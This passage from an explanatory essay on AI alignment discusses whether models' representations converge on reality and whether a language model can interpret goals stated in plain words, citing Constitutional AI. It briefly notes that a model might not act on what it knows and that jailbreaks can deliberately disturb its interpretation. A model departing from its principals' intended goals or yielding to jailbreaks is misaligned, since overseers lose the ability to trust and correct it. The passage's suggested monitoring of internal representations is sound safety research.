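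Two ICML 2026 papers question the philosophical reading of convergence. *Reality and Practice* accepts the measurements but points out that they are purely relational, because they compare how similarly each model represents different inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* draws on debates about mental representation to examine the claim that a unified structure of reality drives the convergence. Like Hu and colleagues' method, these measurements don't show what a representation refers to, which is what a goal depends on.

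### Leaving the interpretation to a language model

Others think language models make much of this unnecessary. To predict well what people write, a language model has to learn what they mean, so developers could state a goal in ordinary words, such as "do what people would want you to do here", and let the model interpret them with its own concepts. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains models using written principles, is one such method.

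On this view, the two ontologies don't have to match. A model trained on text about unicorns can represent what people mean by the word without representing unicorns as real. Similarly, it could represent the 18th-century altruist's reasons for asking about souls and use them to answer the intended question. Even if some of our own concepts turn out to be as mistaken as the concept of a soul, the model will still represent what we believed.

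This is a serious reply to the claim that an AI couldn't know what people's concepts refer to. It doesn't guarantee that the model will act on what it knows, or that the next version will interpret the same words the same way. A person may also mean nothing definite, and then there is no intended answer for the model to find.

Defenders of the approach accept that the wording of a prompt can disturb the interpretation, and that someone can disturb it deliberately with a jailbreak. One suggestion is to find the model's internal representation of what people want and check that the model is still using it. Developers would have to repeat that check after every update.
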